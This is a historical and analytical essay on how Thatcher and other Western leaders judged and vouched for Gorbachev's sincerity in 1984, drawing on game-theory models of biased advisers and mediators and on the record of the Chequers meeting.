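# Thatcher, Mitterrand, Kohl and NATO as Witnesses to Gorbachev's Sincerity, and Who Could Vouch Between AI Powers

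## Why Washington needed other people's judgment of Gorbachev in 1984

In December 1984 Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, met Mikhail Gorbachev, a senior member of the Soviet leadership. Six days later she told the American president, Ronald Reagan, that Gorbachev was a man one could do business with. Thatcher was an endorser, a third party who tells one government whether its rival is sincere. Reagan's government was the recipient, which had to decide whether to believe her. Over the next five years other allied leaders also judged Gorbachev, and they did not always agree with her or with one another. Washington and Beijing now face a similar problem over artificial intelligence, because neither can simply take the other's word about its intentions. The 1980s are a well-documented case of allies trying to help with such a problem.

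The United States had spy satellites, a large intelligence service and four decades of experience with Moscow. It had almost no acquaintance with Gorbachev.

### Relations in 1983 and 1984

Relations between the superpowers had been poor since the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979. In *Political leadership in the Cold War's ending*, the Oxford political scientist Archie Brown traces a further decline to two speeches Reagan gave in March 1983. In one, Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire". In the other, he announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme on defences against ballistic missiles. The Soviet government and many observers thought SDI violated the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, in which the two countries had agreed to keep such defences very small.

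The treaty rested on the idea that neither side had a motive to attack as long as each could destroy the other even after absorbing a surprise attack. A country with a good shield might be tempted to strike first and rely on the shield to stop whatever missiles its victim had left. Moscow saw SDI as that kind of shield. At a White House meeting on 5 December 1984, according to the Office of the Historian's *Minutes of a National Security Planning Group Meeting*, Reagan argued that the Soviet Union looked like the side preparing a first strike, because it had built up both its missiles and its defences. He also wondered aloud whether the United States could give Moscow the SDI technology. Each government therefore saw a sign of aggression in defences that the other considered a precaution.

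A second quarrel concerned intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF), the missiles based in Europe or aimed at it. The Soviet Union had deployed the SS-20, a mobile missile that could reach all of Western Europe. In 1979 NATO decided to respond by deploying American Pershing II and cruise missiles while offering to negotiate. The Pershing II alarmed Moscow because it could arrive within minutes, which might leave Soviet forces no time to launch their own missiles on warning of an attack.

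When the first American missiles reached Europe in late November 1983, the Soviet delegation walked out of the INF talks in Geneva, and the parallel talks on long-range missiles stopped too. The Los Angeles Times (1985) recalled, when the Soviets returned to negotiations, that Moscow had said it would not come back until the new missiles were gone.

At the start of September 1983, a Soviet fighter shot down a South Korean airliner, killing 269 people. In November NATO held a command exercise called Able Archer, which some in Moscow feared was cover for a real attack. Svetlana Savranskaya (2014) writes in *Bringing Down the Walls* that Soviet leaders seriously feared nuclear war and were running a secret intelligence operation to look for signs of one. Reagan gave a conciliatory speech in January 1984, but Yuri Andropov, the Soviet leader, was dying and Moscow hardly noticed.

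SDI then spoiled an early chance to restart negotiations. At the end of June 1984 the Soviet government proposed talks in Vienna on weapons in space. Washington accepted, but wanted to discuss offensive missiles as well. Kenneth Dam, the deputy secretary of state, described the problem in a private note of 16 July, which the Office of the Historian quotes in *Sitting on Mountains of Nuclear Weapons*. He wrote that the Pentagon, and probably Reagan, would not agree to say that the United States was ready to negotiate about SDI. Without some movement on SDI, he thought, the Soviets were unlikely to negotiate about the offensive weapons Washington cared about. By the end of the month Konstantin Chernenko, Andropov's successor, had written that the American position made the negotiations impossible.

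The two governments found a way out after Reagan's re-election. On 22 November they announced new negotiations on "the whole range of questions concerning nuclear and outer space arms" (Reagan Library, 1984). George Shultz, the American secretary of state, would meet Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, in Geneva on 7 and 8 January 1985 to agree on what the negotiations would cover. Washington had not yet settled its own position. At the 5 December meeting, Shultz pointed out that he would be doing the talking in Geneva and said, "I don't know what it is that I am supposed to say."

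### What American intelligence could and could not see

Intelligence agencies could count weapons. On 30 November 1984 a Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) analyst told Reagan and his advisers that the Soviet Union had more than 2,500 long-range missiles and bombers and was developing a successor to every type of missile it had. The National Security Council's minutes, *National Security Planning Group Meeting* (1984), also record his view that Moscow wanted to slow American technology, above all SDI, because the Soviet computer industry could not keep up. He thought Moscow did not expect major agreements soon and that economic trouble was unlikely to force it to make concessions.

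Much of this was sound, but it didn't show whether the Soviet leadership wanted to end the arms race or only to restrain the Americans while its own factories kept building weapons. A leader with either aim would have sent Gromyko to Geneva to complain about SDI. To judge which aim was the real one, Washington needed to know more about the people in charge, and it had little information about them.

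Gorbachev was 53, sat in the Politburo, the committee of about a dozen men who ruled the country, and oversaw agriculture. Brown describes him as number two in the Communist Party by June 1984, but the rank was informal, and at the end of the year American analysts doubted that he still held it. The CIA's *Gorbachev's Political Setback* (1984), a memorandum of 1 November, reported that his position as heir apparent seemed to be "under challenge". He had not spoken at a Central Committee meeting on agriculture, a photograph in *Pravda*, the party newspaper, had placed him below his rival Grigory Romanov, and he had missed a dinner for the Mongolian party leader that Romanov attended. The analysts thought the setback might be temporary, but also that Chernenko and the other old men could hold on until after the party congress of early 1986. Chernenko died four months after the memorandum, and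 Gorbachev succeeded him at once.

The mistake is forgivable, since the analysts were working from evidence such as seating plans and camera angles. These can indicate who is rising, but they carry almost no information about what he would do in power.

American leaders also could not easily meet Soviet leaders and judge them for themselves. Reagan never met Andropov or Chernenko, and he did not receive Gromyko at the White House until September 1984. One channel to Gorbachev ran through businessmen. On 3 December James Giffen, who ran a council for US-Soviet trade, met Gorbachev in Moscow and gave him a letter from Dwayne Andreas, the head of an American grain company, inviting him to tour farms in the United States. Gorbachev would not commit himself and joked about American impatience.

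The White House learned from an intelligence report that Gorbachev had accepted an invitation to visit the United States. In *Gorbachev Accepts Invitation to Visit U.S*, Jack Matlock, the Soviet specialist on the National Security Council staff, considered the problems this raised. A direct official invitation might look like an attempt to go around Chernenko or Gromyko. Gorbachev held no government post that matched a senior American one, and purists would object to grand treatment for someone who was "merely a senior Communist Party official". The press would treat the visit as a summit anyway. A British prime minister could receive him with much less political difficulty, and Thatcher's government had invited him by name in June.

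Thatcher's files on Gorbachev had been little better than the American ones, but in December 1984 Britain had the advantage of access to him. In *Cold War*, an extract from her memoirs, Thatcher (1993) recalled asking in 1983 for everything the government knew about Gorbachev and Romanov, and finding much of it "vague and anecdotal".

### The governments and their stakes

The American government, which would hear the allies' reports, was divided over Soviet intentions. Reagan wanted to negotiate from strength. Shultz believed in keeping lines open to Moscow, while Caspar Weinberger, the secretary of defence, consistently argued that negotiating seemed futile, according to the Office of the Historian's *Preface* to the diplomatic papers of these years. William Casey, the director of the CIA, tended to agree with Weinberger. In 1984 Casey sent Reagan a study of what he called a "stunning array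 of indicators" of growing Soviet aggressiveness. Two of Shultz's officials, Kelly and Montgomery, told Shultz in *CIA Study of Indicators of Increased Soviet Aggressiveness* that they had "serious reservations" about the study's tone and method. By November the quarrel had become personal. Reagan wrote in his *Diary Entry* (1984) for the 14th that things were "so out of hand George sounds like he wants out", and added that Shultz was carrying out the president's policy.

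The allies had interests of their own in how the Americans judged Gorbachev. Thatcher, a Conservative as hostile to communism as Reagan, had accepted American cruise missiles on British soil. She and François Mitterrand, the Socialist president of France, each commanded a small nuclear force, and Moscow wanted compensation for both forces in any deal with Washington. SDI threatened them indirectly. If the Soviet Union answered with a large missile defence, the smallest arsenals would lose their value first. In *Cold War*, a briefing for Shultz before Thatcher's visit, Richard Burt (1984) noted her reservations about the programme and her suggestion that it would start another round of the arms race.

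West Germany had no nuclear weapons of its own and more to lose than anyone if war came. Its Christian Democratic chancellor, Helmut Kohl, had accepted the Pershing II missiles despite large protests. East Germany, the other half of the divided nation, depended on Moscow. Hans-Dietrich Genscher, foreign minister since 1974, belonged to a smaller coalition party, the Free Democrats. He had devoted much of his career to contacts with the East, so a Soviet leader who proved open to cooperation would vindicate him.

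None of these people was a neutral witness, and Washington had been told to be careful. According to the National Security Council minutes, the CIA analyst predicted in the 30 November briefing that Moscow would try to influence American policy through the allies and might prove "quite sophisticated in exploiting differences within the West". Courting one ally to split it from another is known as wedge-driving. A Pentagon sceptic who heard three weeks later that a Soviet visitor had charmed the British prime minister could take this as confirming the CIA's forecast.

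### Sincerity and the ability to deliver

A leader is sincere if he intends what he says he intends. A Soviet leader who calls for deep cuts in nuclear weapons is sincere if he wants them and insincere if he only wants to kill SDI, whether or not he has the power to make the cuts. According to the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Visit by Margaret Thatcher, UK Prime Minister, to Beijing* (1985), China's leader, Deng Xiaoping, asked Thatcher in December 1984 whether she had asked Gorbachev if the Soviet Union was sincere in wanting to disarm. She answered that she had drawn her own conclusions. Asking Gorbachev directly would have achieved little, since any Soviet politician would have said yes.

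A leader's ability to deliver is a separate matter, and depends on his office, his allies, and what the army and the party will tolerate. Americans had better reason to be pessimistic about this. The CIA analyst thought that Chernenko "or his successor" would have little leeway to change Soviet weapons programmes, whatever either man might want. Brown, who admired Gorbachev and was one of the academics Thatcher consulted in 1983, writes that when Gorbachev took power, he was the only one of the ten remaining Politburo members who sought radical political reform. Many historians of the Soviet Union went further and held, in Thatcher's summary, that a totalitarian system left any single person almost no ability to change it. She shared much of their outlook but believed that the right individual might one day challenge the system that had raised him. She published that account in 1993, after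 events had borne her out.

Arguments in Washington often confused whether Gorbachev was sincere with whether he could change the Soviet system. Shultz recalled in The Foreign Service Journal (2016) that the CIA's people "did not think change was possible", a claim about the system that would hold even if Gorbachev were perfectly honest. Weinberger's doubts about negotiating did not depend on Gorbachev's honesty either. This distinction limits what an endorser could usefully report. Several hours of argument with Gorbachev might show whether he believed what he was saying, but no conversation in an English country house could establish how far the Politburo and the army would follow him, especially while another man still led the Soviet Union.

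### Main events, September 1983 to December 1989

- **1 September 1983:** A Soviet fighter shoots down a South Korean airliner.
- **8 September 1983:** Thatcher holds a seminar on the Soviet Union at Chequers, her official country residence.
- **November 1983:** NATO runs the Able Archer exercise. American missiles arrive in Europe and Moscow leaves the INF talks.
- **February 1984:** Andropov dies and Chernenko succeeds him.
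- **22 November 1984:** Washington and Moscow announce new arms negotiations.
- **16 December 1984:** Thatcher meets Gorbachev at Chequers.
- **22 December 1984:** Thatcher reports to Reagan at Camp David, the president's retreat in Maryland.
- **7–8 January 1985:** Shultz and Gromyko agree in Geneva on talks covering long-range missiles, INF, and defence and space.
- **10–12 March 1985:** Chernenko dies, Gorbachev becomes Soviet leader and the Geneva talks open.
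- **October 1985:** Gorbachev visits Mitterrand in Paris.
- **November 1985:** Reagan and Gorbachev meet for the first time, in Geneva.
- **11–12 October 1986:** At Reykjavik the two leaders come close to agreeing to abolish nuclear weapons, then fail over SDI.
- **8 December 1987:** They sign the INF Treaty in Washington, abolishing both countries' intermediate-range missiles.
- **29 May – 2 June 1988:** Reagan visits Moscow and says that "evil empire" belonged to another era.
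- **December 1988:** Gorbachev speaks at the United Nations and meets Reagan and the president-elect, George H. W. Bush, in New York.
- **9 November 1989:** The Berlin Wall opens.
- **2–3 December 1989:** Bush and Gorbachev meet at Malta.

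## When a third party's word counts as evidence

A Soviet leader's assurance that he wanted to disarm was what economists call cheap talk, a message that an insincere sender could send as easily as a sincere one. A costly signal is an act whose consequences would deter an insincere sender from imitating it. The political scientist Andrew Kydd (2003), in *Which Side Are You On?*, gives the example of a state that mobilises its army during a crisis. Any government can announce that it will fight, but one that does not intend to will hesitate to mobilise because mobilisation makes war more likely.

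Cheap talk can still carry information if the two sides want similar things. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Sobel and Crawford, 1982) studies a sender who knows some quantity and a receiver who must act on the sender's message, with consequences for both. In equilibrium the sender reports only which of several ranges the quantity falls in, and the message is more informative when their preferences are more similar. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2024), the sender can reveal everything if their interests are identical, but if their interests are exactly opposed the result is "babbling", in which the receiver learns nothing useful.

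Moscow and Washington both wanted to avoid nuclear war, so their interests were not entirely opposed. But this did little to show whether a Soviet leader was sincere, because he wanted Washington to trust him whether or not he was.

An ally's word might be better evidence than the rival's because the ally shares more of the recipient's interests and may know something the recipient does not, though neither advantage is guaranteed. As Kydd points out, a party with a reason to bluff its opponent has the same reason to bluff any mediator the opponent trusts. An ally who only passes on what a Soviet visitor told him is repeating a claim that an insincere visitor could have made just as easily.

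### Advice that goes against the adviser's leaning

Suppose a president is inclined to reject a Soviet offer. If a dovish adviser recommends accepting it, the president learns little, because the dove would say that of almost any offer. If a hawkish adviser recommends rejecting it, the president will do what he already meant to do. He has good reason to reconsider only if the hawk recommends accepting. *The Value of Biased Information* (Calvert 1985) uses this logic to conclude that, under certain reasonable conditions, a rational leader should seek out advisers who share his own leaning, because their rare dissent could change his mind.

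Myers (1998) applied the argument to foreign policy in *When biased advice is a good thing*. An unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser can alert a leader to the harm a proposal would do. Myers argues that a neutral adviser cannot give the same warning. Leaders who will have to answer for a foreign policy mistake have particular reason to value that warning.

Calvert's advisers recommend one course or another with fixed probabilities and have no aims of their own. Letterie and Swank (1997), in *Learning and signalling by advisor selection*, rebuilt the model with an adviser who cares about the outcome and chooses his recommendation accordingly. A policymaker is considering a project whose benefit could lie anywhere between −*t* and *t*, with every value equally likely. The adviser knows the benefit and has a personal leaning, *a*, which is positive if he likes such projects and negative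 if he doesn't. He recommends the project whenever the benefit plus his leaning is above zero, so the average benefit of the projects he recommends is ½(*t* − *a*).

If *t* is 10, an enthusiast with a leaning of 5 recommends any project with a benefit above −5, and the projects he recommends have an average benefit of 2.5. A sceptic with a leaning of −5 recommends only projects with a benefit above 5, and their average benefit is 7.5. A parliament that leans 4 points against the project would approve it if the sceptic recommended it, but would reject it if only the enthusiast did.

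The sceptic's recommendation is more persuasive, but he turns down many projects that the policymaker would have wanted. Letterie and Swank conclude that the best adviser for informing a leader shares the leader's leaning, while the best one for persuading a doubtful parliament has views closer to parliament's. Reagan needed help both to form his own view of Gorbachev and to persuade an administration in which Weinberger and Casey expected little from negotiation. A hawkish endorser such as Thatcher was better placed than a dove to help with the second task.

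Newspaper endorsements in American elections provide some evidence that people discount predictable advice. *Media Bias and Influence* (Knight and Chiang, 2008) found that endorsements did move voters, but that a left-leaning paper's support for a Democrat moved fewer than the same support from a neutral or right-leaning paper. According to Nieman Lab (2008), Knight and Chiang estimated a 10 per cent chance that *The New York Times* would endorse George W. Bush in 2000, and its endorsement of Al Gore had little effect. They had thought *The Denver Post* more likely to endorse Bush, and its endorsement of Gore was among the most persuasive of the year. Readers could learn a paper's leaning from years of editorials, whereas a government hearing an ally vouch for a new Soviet leader has far less evidence of the ally's leaning.

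### A worked example

Bayes' rule shows how much an endorsement should change the recipient's mind. He starts with a prior, the probability he gives to the rival's being sincere before he hears anything. He then compares how probable the endorsement would be if the rival were sincere with how probable it would be if he were not. The first probability divided by the second is the likelihood ratio. The updated probability, or posterior, is:

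(prior × probability of endorsement if sincere) ÷ (total probability of endorsement)

In an example with invented figures, a president thinks there is a 0.2 chance that a rival is sincere. A hawkish ally would endorse a sincere rival with probability 0.6 and an insincere one with probability 0.1, so the hawk's endorsement raises the president's estimate to 0.12 ÷ (0.12 + 0.08), or 0.6. A dovish ally would endorse a sincere rival with probability 0.95 and an insincere one with probability 0.8, so the dove's endorsement raises the estimate only to 0.19 ÷ (0.19 + 0.64), or about 0.23.

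| What the president hears | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the rival is sincere |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0.20 |
| The dove endorses | 1.19 | 0.23 |
| The hawk endorses | 6 | 0.60 |
| Two independent hawks endorse | 36 | 0.90 |
| The hawk endorses and a second hawk repeats him | 6 | 0.60 |
| The hawk declines to endorse | 0.44 | 0.10 |
| The dove declines to endorse | 0.25 | 0.06 |

The second hawk raises the estimate from 0.6 to 0.9 only if he has examined the rival himself. If he is only repeating the first hawk's verdict, he would say the same thing whether or not the rival was sincere, so the estimate should stay at 0.6. Real allies talk to one another, so most cases fall somewhere between these two. If there is an even chance that the second hawk is only repeating the first, the estimate rises to about 0.69. Each dove adds little evidence even when independent, and it would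 take eleven of them to raise the president's estimate more than one hawk does.

The dove is more useful when he has bad news. His refusal to endorse lowers the estimate to 0.06, further than the hawk's refusal does, because a dove who won't vouch for a rival must have seen something that worried him. Washington therefore had reason to listen to conciliatory allies too, especially for signs of disappointment.

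The hawk's endorsement carries weight because he seldom endorses an insincere rival. If an insincere rival learns to charm hawks and can win the endorsement with probability 0.4 instead of 0.1, the posterior falls from 0.6 to about 0.27. The CIA's warning about wedge-driving implied this kind of risk. The posterior also depends on the prior. A Pentagon official who began at 0.02 would reach only about 0.11 after hearing the same endorsement that took the president to 0.6, so the two men could go on disagreeing without either having misread the evidence.

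### Whether the endorser has a reason to be honest

The example assumes how often each ally would endorse an insincere rival. But a real ally chooses what to report, and may want the recipient to believe something whether or not it is true. Kydd's 2003 model deals with this problem in a dispute that could end in war.

In Kydd's model, two sides bargain over something they can divide. The first is content with the present division. The second may prefer to fight, depending on how much a war would harm it, which the first side does not know. A mediator has imperfect information about that harm and advises the first side before it makes an offer. War would harm the mediator too, and she may also care how the two sides divide the prize. Kydd calls her biased towards the first side if she would like that side to keep more.

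A mediator who cares only about peace will always tell one side that the other is ready to fight, because that report leads the first side to concede more and makes war less likely. The first side can see this, so it ignores her. A mediator who wants the first side to do well has a reason not to recommend needless concessions, so the first side has reason to believe her when she advises it to concede.

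Under Kydd's formulas and illustrative values, a mediator who thinks the second side is probably weak faces a 20 per cent chance of war if she says so and about a 3 per cent chance if she lies, so the temptation to lie is strong. She will be honest whatever she learns only if she cares about the first side's share roughly 0.8 to 1.4 times as much as that side does. If she cares less, she exaggerates the danger to keep the peace, and if she cares more, she plays it down because she doesn't want the first side to concede anything.

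He illustrates the result with two cases. In 1982 Alexander Haig, the American secretary of state, had an envoy warn the Argentine leader, Leopoldo Galtieri, that Britain would fight for the Falkland Islands. The warning was true, but Haig sympathised with Britain and would have had reason to give it whether or not it was true. Galtieri replied, "Why are you telling me this? The British won't fight." In 1999 the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin went to Belgrade during NATO's bombing campaign, while Russian officials were warning the Serbian leader, Slobodan Milosevic, to expect a ground invasion. Russia sympathised with Serbia, and Milosevic accepted NATO's terms. The second case is less clear, because months of bombing could also explain his decision. Kydd also cites a dissenting account in which Russia was no longer on Milosevic's side and the invasion threat mattered little.

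### Trust in place of resolve

Reagan's problem was somewhat different. He needed to know whether a Soviet leader would honour an agreement or exploit it, which was a separate question from how willing Moscow was to fight. Kydd addressed this kind of mistrust in a 2005 draft, *The Honest Broker*, and then in a published article, *When Can Mediators Build Trust?* (2006).

In the draft, two players each decide whether to cooperate. Each receives 1 if both cooperate and 0 if neither does. If only one cooperates, he loses *a* and the other gains *b*. A trustworthy player's *b* is at most 1, so he has no wish to exploit a partner who cooperates. An untrustworthy player's *b* is more than 1, and he never cooperates.

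Mistrust can stop even two trustworthy players from cooperating. If *a* is 1 and *b* is 0.5, a trustworthy player will cooperate only if he thinks the other is at least two-thirds likely to do the same. In the worked example, if every sincere rival would cooperate, one hawk's endorsement would put the president's estimate at 0.6, just short of two-thirds. A second independent endorsement would take it past that threshold.

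The mediator in this model has some information about how each player behaved on an earlier issue, and she speaks to each privately. If all she wants is cooperation, she will vouch for both players regardless of what she knows. If she favours one player, she will vouch for him to the other, since she doesn't mind if he exploits them. To be honest with both, she has to prefer no deal to a deal in which either side cheats the other. Kydd calls such a mediator "exploitation averse".

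Kydd's published article finds that a mediator who will serve only once is credible if she cares about the issue, prefers a moderate outcome, and does not stand to lose too much from conflict. A mediator who wants to keep a reputation for honesty can be credible with limited bias. In the draft's version, the parties never again hire a mediator who has vouched for someone who then cheats.

The two models agree that a mediator who only wants peace is useless, but they seem to disagree about bias. In the 2003 model, the mediator had to favour the side she was speaking to. In the 2006 model, favouring either side made her useless unless she had a reputation to protect. Kydd attributes the difference to the earlier model leaving out mediators who prefer a compromise to either side's favourite outcome. Such a mediator shares each side's wish that it not be exploited.

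The mediator also has a different task in each model, advising one side about the other in 2003 and reassuring both in 2006. An American ally who vouches for Gorbachev in Washington has only the first task. Kydd notes in the draft that a mediator biased towards one player can honestly advise him about the other, because she doesn't want to see him exploited. An ally who would suffer if Moscow deceived Washington could therefore be credible in Washington, though she would be a poor witness to American sincerity in Moscow.

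The endorser's own interest in an agreement still matters. Even an ally who would hate to see Washington cheated may risk it if she stands to gain a lot from an agreement. West Germany had the most to lose from a war, so its word was easier to doubt on these grounds than Britain's.

### Criticism and tests

Some of the argument about bias comes from differing definitions. Kydd discusses a model by Rauchhaus in which neutral mediators can be credible about resolve, and one by Smith and Stam in which biased mediators are not credible about power. Rauchhaus's neutral mediator prefers an outcome between the two settlements on offer, while the unbiased mediator in Kydd (2003) does not care about the settlement at all. Smith and Stam's biased mediator, unlike Kydd's, does not mind war. Because the models differ in these ways, their results can all be true. More recently, Oestman and Wilson (2023),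 in *The Effect of Biased Peacekeepers on Building Trust*, extended the argument about trust to peacekeepers and reasoned that unbiased ones should be the most effective.

Kydd assumes the mediator has some information and asks whether she will report it honestly. Fey and Ramsay (2010), in *When Is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute?*, ask the more basic question of how she obtained it. In their example, a country's cost of fighting is either 0.1 or 0.5, with equal probability, and its opponent does not know which. The opponent's best choice is a harsh demand that the country will accept if its cost is high and reject if its cost is low, so there is a 50 per cent chance of war. A mediator could prevent this by finding out the true cost. But if her word will influence the opponent, a country with a high cost gains 0.4 by telling her that its cost is low. The parties have no reason to lie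 to a mediator whose word will not influence the opponent, but then she cannot reduce the risk of war.

Fey and Ramsay prove that when the parties are free to refuse a settlement, a mediator who only carries information can change the outcome only if some of it comes from a source other than the parties. This holds whatever the mediator's bias and however she conducts the talks. They also reanalysed a data set of 688 disputes between states, in which an earlier study had found that mediation promoted peaceful settlement. When they separated out the mediators who only carried information, those without outside sources had no significant effect on whether a dispute ended. Their example of an informed mediator is Robert Gates, who took findings from American intelligence and war games to India and Pakistan during the crisis of 1990.

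Fey and Ramsay list resolve, ideological commitment and personal preferences among the things a mediator could hardly learn independently. Sincerity is much like these, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to vouch for it. Their proof concerns bargaining under the threat of war, so it doesn't directly settle whether one leader can vouch for another's good faith. But the incentive carries over, because a Soviet visitor who expects his host to report to Washington has every reason to put on a performance for her. She needs evidence that he cannot easily stage, such as his past conduct, his response to an argument he did not prepare for, or reports from her own intelligence service. Even then, psychologists have found reasons to doubt how well people judge sincerity face to face.

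### Five conditions for a useful endorser

The following conditions are this reference's own synthesis of these arguments. None of the papers sets them out as a list.

1. Access to the rival. The endorser has dealt with him directly, or has sources close to him that the recipient lacks. Stroup (2026), in *Constructing the Legitimacy of Mediators*, argues that mediators gain access through legitimacy, which they have to build within particular relationships. A country can therefore have access to one government and none to its neighbour.

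2. Competence to judge. The endorser can tell a sincere rival from an insincere one more often than chance would allow. If she can't, the two probabilities in Bayes' rule are equal and her endorsement is worth nothing, however honest she is. *Third party knowledge and success in civil war mediation* (2020) offers some indirect support from peace agreements between 1989 and 2005, where third parties' diplomatic knowledge of the disputants mattered significantly.

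3. The recipient's trust. The recipient believes that the endorser shares enough of his interests not to mislead him. Haig's warning failed this test in Buenos Aires although it was true.

4. Readiness to report bad news. The endorser would have said so if the rival had seemed insincere, even at the cost of an agreement she wanted. A record of unwelcome reports is good evidence of this.

5. Independence from other endorsers. She formed her judgment from her own evidence, and did not take it from another ally or from the same briefing.

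It is hard to meet all five at once. Kydd observes that good mediators are rare because third parties who know a government well tend to have come to share its view. Haig's long acquaintance with the British helped him understand them but also inclined him to their side. *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) models a leader with a similar choice between an aligned adviser, who knows less or may only repeat what the leader can learn elsewhere, and a better-informed adviser with a stronger bias. As that bias grows, the leader may first drop the aligned adviser, because consulting both would make the informed one less truthful. If it grows further, the leader replaces the informed adviser too. Among the allied ministers of 1984, Genscher was the most exposed to this difficulty, because sceptics in Washington could treat his contacts in the East as a reason to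 distrust his judgment.

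## How Thatcher examined Gorbachev and what she concluded

Thatcher prepared for fifteen months before she met Gorbachev. From the invasion of Afghanistan until 1983, Britain had avoided high-level contact with Soviet leaders, and she did not attend Leonid Brezhnev's funeral. In *Margaret Thatcher and Perceptions of Change in the Soviet Union*, Brown attributes this policy more to her than to the Foreign Office.

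Many of her informal advisers thought the Soviet system could not reform itself. Brown quotes the economist Alec Nove, who said they took the fact that a change had occurred as proof that it was not fundamental. Someone who reasons this way will judge every Soviet leader the same way, so we can learn nothing about any of them from his verdict.

### The seminar of September 1983

When Thatcher decided to hold a seminar on the Soviet Union, the Foreign Office offered her a list of mostly its own people. She rejected it, noting that more than half of them "know less than I do". She approved eight outside specialists instead, and each wrote a short paper.

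The Foreign Office wrote 84 pages, 50 of them on East-West relations. Its officials gave the average age of the Politburo as 67 and complained of "one sick man succeeding another", but did not discuss the next generation or mention Gorbachev. In his own paper on the Soviet political system, Brown called Gorbachev "the best-educated member of the Politburo and probably the most open-minded", and perhaps the most hopeful choice for Soviet citizens and the outside world.

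Brown later obtained Thatcher's annotated copies under the Freedom of Information Act. She had underlined many points in his paper but none of those in Gorbachev's favour. By his account, she first raised the idea of inviting Gorbachev during the discussion on 8 September, when Brown said more about him.

Thatcher remembered it differently. Answering critics who thought Gorbachev had dazzled her, she wrote, "I spotted him because I was searching for someone like him." Brown accepts this only for the period after the seminar. He has an obvious stake in the story, but the missing underlinings support him. If he is right, Thatcher's interest in Gorbachev began with an academic's assessment, and her later judgment was not wholly independent of it. Her defence is also weak because someone searching for a reformer is more likely to mistake a clever impostor for one.

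After the academics left, the ministers settled on a cautious policy. John Coles, Thatcher's private secretary, recorded that Britain would build up contacts slowly and announce nothing. It would assume that any change in the Soviet system "would not be fundamental", at least in the medium term. Thatcher would not travel to see Andropov, but she was willing to receive his potential successors in London.

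### Trudeau's report and the invitation

Gorbachev had toured Canada in May 1983 and talked with the prime minister, Pierre Trudeau. When Thatcher visited Canada a little over a fortnight after the seminar, Trudeau gave her a favourable account of him. In a passage that Brown quotes, she recalled that Gorbachev had "been prepared to argue and make at least verbal concessions". She added that she had not yet foreseen how important he would be.

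Trudeau was much more sympathetic to détente than Thatcher, so by Calvert's reasoning about biased advisers, his praise of Gorbachev should not have changed her view much. But he had also reported how Gorbachev behaved in an argument, and she could later compare that with what she saw herself.

After Thatcher met Chernenko at Andropov's funeral in February 1984, her foreign secretary, Geoffrey Howe, wanted to invite Chernenko to Britain. Thatcher thought it was too early and had invitations sent to several other senior Soviet figures. Gorbachev's was delivered on 14 June. It formally came from the chairman of the House of Commons Foreign Affairs Committee, because Gorbachev held the equivalent post in the Soviet parliament, but the Foreign Office had drafted it. Howe told the British ambassador to make clear that the prime minister would receive Gorbachev.

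On 14 December, the evening before Gorbachev arrived, Thatcher and Howe questioned four academics and a businessman at Downing Street. They asked Brown to speak specifically about Gorbachev. Charles Powell, who had succeeded Coles, wrote speaking notes for the meeting and the lunch, and Thatcher added her own.

### The lunch

The Gorbachevs came to Chequers on Sunday 16 December. The conversation at lunch began with the Soviet economy. Gorbachev described a shift from large industrial plants to smaller projects, and Thatcher asked whether reform would be easier if local enterprises could run themselves. He indignantly denied that Moscow ran everything. He said that the Soviet system produced faster growth and that if she visited, she would see that its people lived "joyfully".

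Thatcher asked why, in that case, the authorities did not let them leave, and pressed him on Jewish emigration to Israel in particular. Gorbachev claimed that 80 per cent of those who had asked to leave had been able to, and that the rest had worked in areas related to national security. She believed neither claim. She also raised the cases of the dissidents Andrei Sakharov and Anatoly Shcharansky. Afterwards the two sides agreed that if journalists asked about emigration, she would say that Gorbachev had referred to existing Soviet legislation and had nothing new to add.

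The National Union of Mineworkers had been on strike since March, and Thatcher suspected that Moscow was helping to pay for it. Journalists who later wrote about the official notes differ on how directly she raised this with Gorbachev. In Raw Story's *Margaret Thatcher's courting of Mikhail Gorbachev revealed in top secret file* (2014), she accuses him of funding the strike, whereas in The Financial Express' *Gorby versus Thatcher* she only alludes to possible Soviet money. 10 Downing Street's *Meeting with Mr Gorbachev* (1984), which contains Powell's letter and his record of the afternoon, gives the reply the two leaders agreed to make public: so far as Gorbachev was aware, no money had gone from the Soviet Union to the miners' union, and the strike was an internal British matter.

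Gorbachev's answers about emigration and the miners were the most checkable things he said that day. Thatcher thought the emigration answer was false, and he had qualified the one about the miners in a way that would protect him if it turned out to be wrong. Neither answer was a reason to think he was unusually candid.

### The afternoon talks

After lunch most of the British party withdrew. Thatcher, Howe and Powell talked with Gorbachev and two of his advisers, Leonid Zamyatin and Alexander Yakovlev, from three o'clock until ten to six. They had planned to stop at half past four, but Gorbachev wanted to go on.

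When they discussed arms, Gorbachev produced a full-page diagram from *The New York Times* comparing the three million tonnes of explosive used in the Second World War with the fifteen billion tonnes in the superpowers' arsenals. He warned of a nuclear winter, the collapse of the climate after a nuclear war. Thatcher replied that she was more concerned about the incineration and death that would come first. She said that nuclear weapons had prevented war, though far fewer would be enough. Gorbachev said that leaders now had only minutes to decide whether an attack was real, and quoted a proverb that once a year "even an unloaded gun can go off".

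Thatcher and Gorbachev agreed that both sides had too many weapons, but he did not say which ones Moscow would give up. He told her that the Soviet delegation would bring "serious new proposals" to Geneva and that Chernenko was ready for "the most radical measures", assurances that any Soviet visitor could have given.

Gorbachev was more specific about SDI, saying that if the Americans were using it as a bargaining position, the Soviet Union could bargain too. He also called the American attitude to Western Europe over SDI "egotistic", inviting an American ally to feel aggrieved. Thatcher later wrote that she knew she was dealing with "a wily opponent" who would exploit any division between her and Reagan, and that she told Gorbachev bluntly he could not divide them.

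She had nevertheless shown Gorbachev where she disagreed with Reagan. According to 10 Downing Street's record, she told him that Reagan dreamed of using SDI to rid the world of nuclear weapons, and that this was "not a viable dream" because defences would set off another round of the arms race. In her memoirs, she recalled also telling him that she strongly favoured going ahead with the programme. In Powell's record, she says only that stopping the research was not feasible.

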